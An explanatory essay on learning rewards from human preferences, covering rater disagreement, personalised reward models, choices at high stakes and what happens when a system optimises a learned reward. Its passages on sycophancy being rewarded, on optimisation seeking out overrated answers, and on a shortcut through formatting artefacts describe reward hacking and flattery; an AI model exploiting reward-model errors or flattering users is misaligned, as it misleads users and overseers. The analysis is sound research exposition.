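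*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does, however, show how consistent PRISM participants are with themselves. The study brought 530 of them back two years later to talk to four chatbots, then rate and rank the conversations. In 68.8% of cases, the chatbot a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first. Across the full rankings, the reported agreement implies that a person's ratings and rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. A perfect model of each person would then predict between 78% and 88% of pairs correctly.

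A pooled accuracy of 64% is well below that, so reward models probably miss much of what is predictable about individuals. The comparison is rough, though, because the original PRISM answers came from older chatbots and may have been harder to tell apart, and people who rate and rank in one sitting may try to be consistent.

### When raters disagree

Disagreement between raters limits accuracy and can also change which answer the model scores highest. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C last, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. Raters always follow their rankings, and the developer collects unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores B at 0.31, A at 0 and C at −1.24.

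| Pair | What raters choose | What the fitted model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A or B | 60% choose A | 42% choose A |
| A or C | 60% choose A | 78% choose A |
| B or C | 100% choose B | 82% choose B |

The model ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. It predicts 67% of choices correctly, whereas ranking A first, then B, then C would predict 73%. Two raters picked at random would agree on 68% of choices.

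The model ranks B first because of the comparisons with C. Every rater prefers B to C, but 40% prefer C to A, and the model has to fit both results with a single set of scores. It would rank A first if the developer removed C, or if raters compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each of the other pairs. The winner therefore depends partly on which comparisons the developer collects.

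Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this result is general. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores put answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. B ranks first because it wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, averaging 70%, while A averages 60% and C averages 20%.

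Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. A is such an option here. Many people would still consider B the fairer answer, because B is everyone's first or second preference while 40% of raters put A last. But a developer who uses the standard loss has adopted this voting rule, probably without intending to.

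The theorem applies to disagreement between people and to any other *hidden context*, which is Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a judgement but isn't available to the model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students in the United States. The reward model therefore learns to give low scores to information about the grant, which is slightly better for most students but much worse for the few who need the money.

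Here the majority's preferred answer wins, unlike in the example with three answers. The loss occurs because each comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how much it matters to them. If 80% of students would lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% would gain 20, including it would be worth 3.2 points on average, but the answer that includes it would still lose 80% of comparisons.

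Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to rank B last, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C. A would then come first, with an average of 60%, compared with 50% for C and 40% for B. This concern is more realistic for a campaign group that rates political answers than for a paid worker with no stake in the result.

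Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic, in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others whether they avoided harm. They trained the model on the combined data without labels showing which instructions each rater had followed. It still identified answers on which the two aims conflicted, because it gave those answers a wide range of scores.

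Jailbreaks are requests designed to get a chatbot to do something it should refuse. A harmful but detailed answer might score highly for helpfulness and poorly for harmlessness. When the researchers judged answers by the lower end of their range of scores, the model ranked harmful answers higher much less often.

A wide range of scores is a useful warning, but it doesn't settle what to do. With the Pell Grant, caution could mean leaving the information out because most students dislike it, or including it because a few badly need it. The range also can't show whether raters disagree with one another or individual raters change their minds from day to day, unless the dataset records who made each choice.

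### Personalised reward models

If a developer knows who made each comparison, a reward model can learn each person's preferences. PRISM includes this information but has only about 19.5 comparisons per person on average, according to *EXACT* (2026). That study trained a separate reward model for each person in samples of ten PRISM participants. The models' accuracy ranged from 50% to 59%, depending on the underlying language model, and was lower than that of a model trained on everyone's pooled data.

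Most personalised models therefore share information between people. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) compared several in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using data from 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only requests that left room for personal taste and pairs of answers on which AI judges disagreed. On PRISM, a pooled model predicted people's choices correctly 64.3% of the time, while three earlier personalised models built on the same language model scored between 54% and 58%.

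Ryan and colleagues also developed their own method, which writes a description of each person from their past choices and gives it to the reward model with a few example choices. *One Adapts to Any* instead learns a starting point from which the model can adapt to a new person after a few comparisons. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to infer what a person cares about, write a list of criteria, and score answers against it.

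| Study and data | Pooled model | Personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| *One Adapts to Any*, PRISM | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| *One Adapts to Any*, Reddit summaries | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 72.7% |

Most of these differences are small, and those in Ryan and colleagues' results are within the margin of error. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba report the largest gains. Their model reached 68.1% on PRISM and 75.9% on Chatbot Arena when it produced 16 sets of scores for each person, added 8 based on similar people and averaged them.

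Some of that improvement may have nothing to do with personalisation. The pooled model didn't write out criteria or average many attempts, and either could help without information about the person. But another of their results suggests that personal history matters. The model was right on 65.8% of PRISM comparisons when it used 8 sets of scores based on the person's own history, but on only 57.7% when the 8 sets were based on similar people's histories.

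Averages can also hide people whom the model serves badly. In *One Adapts to Any*, the personalised model was right only 38% of the time for the lowest-scoring tenth of PRISM participants. That is worse than guessing, but it isn't good evidence that the model learned the opposite of what these people wanted. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person's score came from ten independent comparisons, the lowest tenth would average about 37% by chance alone.

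Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured more directly what personal information adds. Their model splits each person's reward into a shared part and a personal part, so they could remove the personal part and see how much accuracy fell. They tested it on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset from 15,000 people in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment because existing ways of collecting comparisons missed some preferences.

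Deleting the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 people from Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. The result was similar for people with more than 250 comparisons, so lack of data is probably not the whole explanation. The personal parts were no more useful on PRISM.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues altered the PRISM data to give two groups of people exactly opposite tastes in one respect. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, which shows that the method can find a strong and simple difference from the same number of comparisons. It could still miss weaker differences or more complicated ones, such as a preference for short answers while driving and long ones at home.

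In the same study, Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the published code for *LoRe* (2025), which had reported that its personalised model predicted preferences more accurately than other methods. The code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred answer by avoiding the brackets. When they fixed the formatting, the model's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it started from.

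A small gain in predictive accuracy might still make a chatbot noticeably better to use. PRISM-X tested this by training one chatbot on everyone's PRISM comparisons and another that also learned something about each person. Both learned from the comparisons without a separate reward model. In blind tests, participants then compared both with the original chatbot and with one that received a written description of the user.

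| Chatbot | Chosen as best first answer | Average rating compared with original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on PRISM, personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on PRISM, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on other people's preferences, and personalisation added about 1.5 points to ratings on a 100-point scale. That gain is probably real, but the difference in first choices between the personalised and pooled chatbots was not quite statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues note that pooled training may also capture some individual preferences, because what people ask about is a clue to what they like.

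They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Like the digital twins in the previous section, the simulation predicted averages much better than individual choices. It reproduced the chatbots' overall popularity almost perfectly. But even when given a participant's real conversations, it identified their favourite chatbot only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

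A high score on a personalised benchmark can also be misleading. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the best reward model reached 75.9% in one of three subject areas. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote each pair of answers, one to meet a particular user's criteria and the other to violate them. The main tests gave reward models no information about the user, so the score can't measure how well they adapt to individual users. Human checkers rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness, and the models may have used this difference to recognise them. Gemini 3 Flash also achieved the best score, possibly because its own writing was easier for it to judge.

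### What a comparison expresses

A reward model may predict someone's choices correctly and still be wrong about what they want. In PRISM-X, people preferred longer answers, and the odds of an answer being chosen rose by 57% with each extra 100 characters. They also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic chatbots, which flattered them or agreed with them too readily. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score flattery highly, although people who enjoy it in a short test may not want it from an adviser they rely on.

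The standard formula also makes an assumption about what people are judging. When researchers ask someone to compare two short clips of behaviour, such as two stretches of driving, they usually assume that the person adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When every action has a certain result and later rewards count in full, this shortfall, or regret, is

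$$\text{regret}=V^*(\text{start})-\Bigl[\text{rewards in the clip}+V^*(\text{end})\Bigr]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward from behaving as well as possible from that point on.

Suppose Ben's best route to work takes 30 minutes, and his reward is minus the number of minutes he drives. In one clip he drives along that route for 10 minutes. In another he drives around the block for 10 minutes and returns home. The rewards in each clip total −10, so the standard assumption predicts that people will be evenly split between them. But the regret is 0 for the useful drive and 10 for the pointless one, which leaves Ben still 30 minutes from work. A regret model with $\beta$ at 1 predicts that almost everyone will prefer the useful drive, which is surely right.

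Knox and colleagues tested both assumptions on real people's preferences. Regret described the preferences better, and learning with the regret model also led to better performance. This is good evidence that the standard assumption can be wrong, but they left open whether regret is better in general and whether the method works with large neural networks. Regret also requires judges to know what the best behaviour would have been, and someone who doesn't know the city may not realise that Ben is driving in circles.

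*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge behavior by regret but researchers assume they compare total reward. The fitted numbers then measure how much worse each action is than the best one available, a quantity called the *optimal advantage*. If each minute of a trip has a reward of −1, for example, the fitted number is 0 for every minute on the best route and negative only for wasted minutes.

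In the example with Ben, these numbers differ from his true reward only by potential shaping, so they rank all his routes correctly as long as the map stays the same. If the council closes a bridge on his usual route, he still dislikes spending time in the car as much as before, but the old numbers can be wrong because they depend on which route used to be best.

The two assumptions make the same predictions when raters compare complete answers to a single request. Both answers are measured against the same best possible answer, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. The predictions can differ when raters compare unfinished work, such as the first few steps of two attempts to fix a computer program. An attempt that has achieved little so far may be close to a solution, and a rater who notices this will prefer it, but the sum of rewards so far doesn't include how close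 it is.

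## Rare choices with high stakes

Most of the choices researchers use to fit and test these models are routine, and mistakes do little harm. A system that acts for people, or around them, will also encounter rare choices where a wrong prediction could lead to someone losing their savings or their life. Good average accuracy is weak evidence that a model will predict these choices well, partly because the data contain few of them and partly because people may choose differently when a lot is at stake.

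### How many cases a test needs

A self-driving car approaching a crossing has to predict whether each person at the kerb will wait. Suppose one person in 10,000 steps out without looking. A model that always predicts waiting is right 99.99% of the time, but a car that relied on it would never brake for the people it might hit. Another model looks for warning signs, such as someone walking fast while staring at a phone. It catches nine in ten of those who step out and raises a false alarm for 1% of those who wait. For a million people at the kerb, the results are:

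| Model | Caught stepping out | False alarms | Percentage correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predicts waiting | 0 of 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Looks for warning signs | 90 of 100 | 9,999 | 99.00% |

For every person who steps out, the model that looks for warning signs also makes the car slow down for about 110 people who would have waited. These unnecessary slowdowns are a nuisance, but the model could prevent most of the collisions. The model that never makes the car brake is still correct more often, so a comparison by percentage correct would favor it.

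As with Ben's drive to the hospital, log-likelihood barely changes. If both models are well calibrated, the one that uses warning signs scores only about 0.0004 higher per person. A slightly better forecast of something common, such as which way people turn after crossing, could easily outweigh that difference.

A developer can avoid this problem by testing the model on critical cases alone. Suppose the aim is to show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails in fewer than 1 critical case in 1,000. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would get through $n$ cases without a failure with probability $0.999^n$. That probability has to fall to 5% before a perfect record is convincing:

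$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000$$

If one choice in 10,000 is critical, finding 3,000 critical choices takes about 30 million recorded choices. One failure among these 3,000 raises the requirement to about 4,700 critical choices, or 47 million choices in total.

Ben drives to work about 250 times a year, so he would need 120,000 years to make 30 million choices. Pooling many drivers makes that number reachable, but the result describes drivers on average and could hide a group for whom the model often fails. The Google Maps study tested its rewards on 10 million trips. If one trip in 10,000 was critical, that test set contained about 1,000 critical trips, and a perfect record would show only that the failure rate on such trips was below about 0.3%. Someone would also have to find those trips and work out what each driver should have done, because the records contain only what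 the drivers did.

Most organisations don't have that much data about emergencies. They can instead assume that a formula fitted to ordinary choices also holds for choices with higher stakes, or ask people what they would do. Researchers have found problems with both approaches.

### Extending a formula to larger stakes

Suppose a customer compares two insurance policies that are hard to tell apart, and the better one is worth 5 dollars more to her. Boltzmann rationality with $\beta$ at 0.2 per dollar predicts that she picks it 73% of the time. If the gap is 500 dollars, the predicted odds in favour of the better policy are $e^{100}$ to one, a near certainty. This second prediction rests entirely on the formula, because all the data were about small gaps.

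Other formulas fit the small choices just as well. People might choose at random 2% of the time because they are tired or misread the form. Or they might respond to the ratio between two values, so that mistakes grow in proportion to the sums involved. With suitable settings, the chance of picking the better policy is:

| Choice rule | Worth $20 or $25 | Worth $200 or $250 | Worth $2,000 or $2,500 |
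| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann | 73% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| Boltzmann with 2% random choices | 73% | 99% | 99% |
| Only the ratio matters | 73% | 73% | 73% |

The difference also affects what a model learns. If the customer takes the worse policy when the gap is 500 dollars, the plain Boltzmann rule gives her choice a probability of almost zero. A fitting procedure will then favor nearly any other explanation, including that she wanted the worse policy. If the rule allows for 2% random choices, her choice had a probability of 1%, and a slip is a reasonable explanation.

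A television game show provides some evidence that errors grow with the stakes. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The average prize at the start was about €400,000 in the Dutch edition and €25,000 in the German one. When the researchers assumed that every choice within an edition was equally noisy, they estimated substantially more noise in the Dutch edition than in the other two. Letting the noise grow with the spread of possible outcomes improved the fit. A single $\beta$ doesn't describe all three editions, but the stakes may not be the reason. Dutch contestants also tended to have more prizes still in play, so their choices may have been noisier because they were more complicated.

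The reward function has the same weakness as the choice rule. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 students and business school staff ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points. Someone who cared only about average winnings would pick the safe gamble four times and then switch, so the number of safe choices measures how strongly a person avoids risk.

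At these low stakes, participants made about 5.2 safe choices on average. At least two standard utility curves fit that result, because both predict about five safe choices. One assumes *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that a person's feelings about winning or losing a particular sum don't depend on how much money is already involved. The other assumes *constant relative risk aversion*, meaning that a person's choices stay the same if every payment is multiplied by the same number.

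Holt and Laury then multiplied the payments by 20. The model with constant absolute risk aversion now predicted nine safe choices, while the model with constant relative risk aversion still predicted five. People made 6.0 on average. Choices at low stakes could not have distinguished the two models, but at higher stakes the first predicted too many safe choices and the second too few.

The researchers fitted a curve that combines the two:

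$$u(x)=\frac{1-e^{-a x^{1-r}}}{a}$$

Here $x$ is the payment in dollars, and the estimates were $a=0.029$ and $r=0.269$. When the higher payment has a 70% chance, this model predicts that 20% of people will choose the safe gamble at the original stakes and 64% when every payment is 90 times larger. It described choices well over the whole range Holt and Laury studied, from a few dollars to a few hundred.

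Holt and Laury's utility curve failed to predict contestants' choices on the game show. According to Post and colleagues, contestants with this curve would generally have taken the first cash offer, which was usually less than a tenth of the average remaining prize, but none of the 151 did. The curve levels off so quickly that $1,000 has 99% of the utility of any larger sum, so a chance of €5 million is hardly more attractive than €1,000 in cash. Holt and Laury could not have found this problem in their data, because they had no payments above a few hundred dollars.

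### Choices after good and bad luck

In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant picks one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a different sum. In the Dutch edition, the sums ran from one cent to €5 million. The contestant opens some of the other briefcases, eliminating the prizes inside, and a "banker" then offers cash for the one she picked. She can accept or open more briefcases and wait for another offer. No skill is involved and she always knows which prizes remain, so the show provides unusually good evidence about real choices over large sums, although people may behave differently on television than at home.

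A Dutch contestant named Frank opened a briefcase containing €500,000, the last large prize, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He turned down an offer of €2,400. Two rounds later he had two briefcases left, one with €10 and one with €10,000. He turned down €6,000, although the gamble was worth only €5,005 on average, and won €10.

Post and colleagues found similar behaviour in many unlucky contestants. They classed people as losers if the average remaining prize would be low for that round even after the best possible next briefcase, and as winners if it would be high even after the worst. The table shows how often each group accepted an offer, including in a classroom version described below:

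| | Losers | Neither | Winners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch television, average prize about €400,000 | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Classroom, average prize about €40 | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Losers were the least likely to accept the banker's offers, although these were a relatively high share of their average remaining prize. Winners, who had the most at stake, also accepted less often than the people in the middle. A utility curve over money can explain the losers' choices if people take more risks with smaller sums, but then winners should accept most often.

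Prospect theory can explain both groups if people judge an offer against a *reference point*, the sum that separates gains from losses in their minds, and if that point is slow to change. Post and colleagues illustrate this with two remaining prizes, €25,000 and €75,000. A gain counts as its size to the power of 0.88, and a loss counts as 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The lowest acceptable offer then depends on what the contestant had been expecting:

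| Luck so far | Reference point | Lowest acceptable offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither good nor bad | €50,000 | €44,169 |
| Bad | €75,000 | €52,255 |
| Good | €25,000 | €47,745 |

The unlucky contestant still thinks of €75,000 as the normal result, so both €25,000 and a cash offer feel like losses, and the gamble offers a chance to avoid a loss. The lucky contestant has less to fear from continuing, because even the smaller prize isn't a loss.

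A prospect theory model with a slowly changing reference point predicted 85% of the Dutch decisions correctly, compared with 76% for a standard utility curve. The comparison slightly favors prospect theory, because that model had more adjustable numbers and Post and colleagues scored both models on the same decisions they had used to fit them. They add that a more unusual utility curve that depended on earlier luck might do as well. They are more confident that any good model has to include what happened earlier in the game.

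Inverse reinforcement learning has difficulty with choices that depend on past expectations. Two contestants with the same briefcases and the same cash offer would normally be in the same state, so a model would predict the same choice for both. A researcher could add each person's past expectations to the state, but most datasets don't include them. A model fitted to ordinary contestants would also be least reliable just after a shock, when a person may most need help. It could not be used to determine whether Frank's refusal of €6,000 was a mistake or what he wanted.

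The same study contains the best evidence that some patterns of choice persist despite a large change in stakes. Losers accepted offers least often in all three television editions and in the classroom, where the average prize was as little as a ten-thousandth of the Dutch one. The researchers ran the classroom game twice, with different students from the same university, once with an average prize of about €40 and once with about €400. Students stopped in round 6.9 on average in both versions. The highest offers they turned down averaged 82.4% of the remaining prizes' average value in the €40 version and 82.5% in the €400 version.

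With about 40 players in each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but the results were very similar across versions. They seem to conflict with Holt and Laury's finding that people became more cautious as payments rose. This may be because Holt and Laury's participants had just made the same choices for a few dollars, which made the later payments look large, while the students saw only one set of prizes and had nothing smaller to compare it with. Post and colleagues conclude that people seem to respond more to how the stakes compare with what they expect than to the absolute amount. If that is right, a model may predict choices well for people who are used to large sums but badly for someone who faces one for the first time.

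### Odds learned from experience

Game show contestants can see every remaining prize on a board, but drivers, patients and investors usually have to learn the odds of a disaster from their own experience, and they may never have experienced one.

Suppose the motorway closes on one morning in 100 and traps everyone on it for three hours. After 50 mornings on the motorway, 61% of drivers have never seen a closure. The rest have seen at least one in 50 trips, which is at least twice the true rate. Drivers who mind being trapped equally may therefore choose different routes only because of what they have seen. A model that assumes everyone knows the true risk will instead infer that those who keep using the motorway hardly mind being trapped and that those who avoid it dread it.

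Ralph Hertwig and colleagues showed in 2004 that people's choices about such risks depend on how they learn about them. People who read a description of a gamble chose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned about the same kind of gamble by sampling its results chose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. A sign at the motorway entrance giving the true odds of a closure could therefore change many drivers' choices without changing how much any of them mind being trapped. A model that had learned its rewards from choices made before the sign went up would not predict the change.

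### Imagined choices and real ones

Researchers who can't observe enough high-stakes choices often ask people to imagine them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended this method in 1979 on the assumption that people often know how they would behave. Holt and Laury tested it by asking most of their participants to make the high-stakes choices for imaginary money, and then again for cash. Participants made the low-stakes choices for cash both before and after. The average numbers of safe choices out of ten were:

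| Size of the high payments | Low stakes, before | High, imaginary | High, real | Low stakes, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

People who imagined large payments chose much as they did for small ones. With real money, they became more cautious as the sums grew. In the version with the largest payments, where the risky gamble paid $346.50 or $9, 6 of the 18 participants refused it until the higher payment was certain. Among the 93 people who made both real and imaginary choices at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 42 didn't change and 7 were less cautious. A model fitted to the imaginary choices would have mispredicted how cautious people were with real money, both on average and for many individuals.

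The main doubt about this experiment is that everyone made the low-stakes choices first, so some of the change might have come from practice. The return to about 5.5 safe choices at the end suggests otherwise, but Harrison and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that people might have repeated their earlier answers to be consistent. Holt and Laury responded with new data that avoided order effects. Other experiments have given mixed results, and in some of them people made the same choices for real and imaginary money. Imaginary choices may be good enough for small gambles, but it seems unsafe to assume so for large ones.

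Moral choices raise the same question, and experiments on them are harder to run. Most research uses versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice to create a real dilemma. Each participant saw a cage of five mice and a cage with one mouse, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, although the machine never delivered a shock.

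Of the 192 students who faced the real cages, 16% left the button alone. Of 83 others who only read about the situation, 34% said they would leave it alone. A forecast based on the imagined choices would have predicted about twice as many refusals as occurred.

The researchers also tried to predict who would press the button. All the students had answered ten standard trolley questions, rating on a five-point scale how acceptable it was to sacrifice one to save several. Among those who imagined the mice, each extra point roughly doubled the odds of saying they would press it. Among those who faced real mice, each extra point raised the odds by about a third, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Students who found sacrifice more acceptable did, however, have fewer doubts about their decision and feel less uncomfortable making it.

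This evidence is weaker than it first appears. On average, participants in the real version thought it slightly more likely than not that no shock would come, so many may have treated the dilemma as partly imaginary. Bostyn and colleagues still found the same results when they excluded or adjusted for the most sceptical participants. Evans and Brandt raised a more serious criticism. They tested directly whether answers to the trolley dilemmas predicted imagined choices better than real ones, and found no significant difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small to settle that question.

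In a larger experiment with human victims, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) asked 438 people to decide whether a painful electric shock should go to two people or to a third person instead. The victims were working with the researchers, but the harm was real. Here, answers to the standard questions did predict what people did. The two studies differed in both size and victims, so it isn't clear why their results differed. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes the evidence that trolley answers predict moral behaviour as "rather mixed", which still seems fair. We can probably learn something about individuals from their answers to imagined dilemmas, but not enough to base a model on those answers alone.

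Participants in the 2024 experiment made the decision twice, and 35% chose differently the second time. They already knew how their first decision had turned out, so some may have been alternating between victims or reacting to the sight of someone in pain. A model that included the first outcome might predict their choices better. If the changes were instead ordinary inconsistency, the limit given earlier for repeated choices would apply, and no model of each person could be right more than about 77% of the time.

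Inconsistency matters most if it is concentrated in the hardest cases. Suppose a hospital wants to model how a doctor chooses between two patients who need the same kidney, and tests her twice on the same 100 pairs. In 90 of them one patient has a much stronger claim, and she repeats 98% of her choices. In the other 10 the claims are close, and she repeats only 60%. She repeats 94% overall, which would allow a model to predict up to 97% of her choices correctly, but on the close pairs even a perfect model could predict at most 72%. When her two answers to a pair disagree, the hospital also has no obvious reason to treat either one as her real judgement.

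## What happens when a system optimises an inferred reward

If a model misjudges one plan in 10,000 and is used only to predict what people will do, it makes a bad prediction about one time in 10,000. A system that uses the same model to choose a plan picks the one with the highest score, which may be high because the plan is good or because the model overrates it. The more plans the system compares, the more likely it is to find one that the model badly overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a reward model that is accurate on average can produce large regret, because optimisation concentrates on answers where the model's errors are large and positive.

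### One bad plan in 10,000

Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic jams, and a system can choose among 10,000 plans, which it scores with a reward inferred from commuters' past choices. For all but one plan, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining plan clears the roads by closing the only entrance to the hospital. Commuters' past choices contained no information about access to the hospital, so the inferred reward gives this plan 100, although its true value is −1,000.

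In an ordinary test, this reward would rank 99.98% of random pairs of plans correctly, because it makes a mistake only when one of the two is the bad plan. Its average error would be 0.11 points. But a system that picks the plan with the highest score will choose the bad plan every time, while one that picks at random would get an average of 4.9.

The result depends on how hard the system searches. Suppose it draws some plans at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and carries out the one with the highest score:

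| Plans drawn | Average inferred score | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10.8 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 | −86 |
| 10,000 | 66.9 | −628 |

The true value is highest when the system searches about nine plans and then falls, while the inferred score keeps rising. Someone who saw only the inferred score would conclude that more searching was always better. Testing the system with nine plans would probably not reveal the problem, because the bad plan would turn up in fewer than one test in 1,000.

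Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. If a flaw affects only the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of options, it can change the average result of drawing $N$ options by at most $N\delta$ times the range of true values. For nine plans, that limit is 0.9 points, almost exactly the loss the bad plan causes.

A much milder error can still do harm. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a third answer 2% of the time. The reward ranks the two ordinary answers correctly but scores the third highest because of an irrelevant feature. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so average acceptability is 0.74 before optimisation and falls to 0.4 if the generator learns to give only the highest-scoring answer.

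### When low error still allows high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error on the training data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some realistic training distributions still allow high regret.

The traffic plans illustrate both results. If the data cover all 10,000 plans equally, the errors add up to 10,000 times the average error. The chosen plan can be worse than the best one by at most the sum of the errors on those two plans, so regret can't exceed 10,000 times the average error. Guaranteeing a loss of less than 1 point would therefore require an average error below 0.0001, about a thousandth of the actual average error.

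If the bad plan makes up only one in a million training examples, the average error falls to 0.0011, but a system that picks the highest-scoring plan still chooses the bad one and loses just as much. Making the bad plan rare enough would bring the average error below any fixed limit without reducing the regret.

A standard inequality separates the two causes of the loss:

$$\bigl|\text{average error on chosen plans}\bigr|\;\le\; C\times\sqrt{\text{average squared error on training data}}$$

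$$C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}\left[\left(\frac{\text{probability that the system chooses the plan}}{\text{probability of the plan in the training data}}\right)^2\right]}$$

If the system chooses each plan as often as it appears in the data, $C$ is 1. If the data cover all 10,000 plans equally and the system always chooses the same one, $C$ is 100. In that case, the square root of the average squared error is 11, so the limit is 1,100, which is exactly how far the inferred reward overrates the bad plan.

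*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound with the same two ingredients for chatbots. The bound holds only if every answer the chatbot might give has some probability of appearing in the training data. Researchers call this condition *coverage*. Without it, low error on the training data does not guarantee low error on answers that never appear there.

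*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a related limit on regret, in which the part that depends on coverage can be arbitrarily large. For this limit, the labelled examples have to cover what a system would do under the inferred reward, what it would do under the true reward, and the behaviour in between. Labelling a million more ordinary traffic plans would therefore help less than labelling the few that the system is likely to choose. But nobody knows in advance what a system with the true reward would do, so the developer has to cover a range of plausible rewards.

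Limiting the reward to a few features can also help, as it does when the choice rule is slightly wrong. But a reward based only on travel time and tolls would leave out the hospital.

### A true score that rises and then falls

Chatbot developers deliberately optimise for a reward model's score. Two methods are reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* selection, in which the chatbot writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept, as in the traffic example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true score changes as this optimisation continues.

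Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each smaller model and scored its answers with the gold model.

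They measured the amount of optimisation by the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised chatbot and the original one, which is zero if the two give every answer equally often. For best-of-n it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both formulas the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1 with about 150 answers, then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than if they had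 fitted it to all the results afterwards.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked after about the same amount, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

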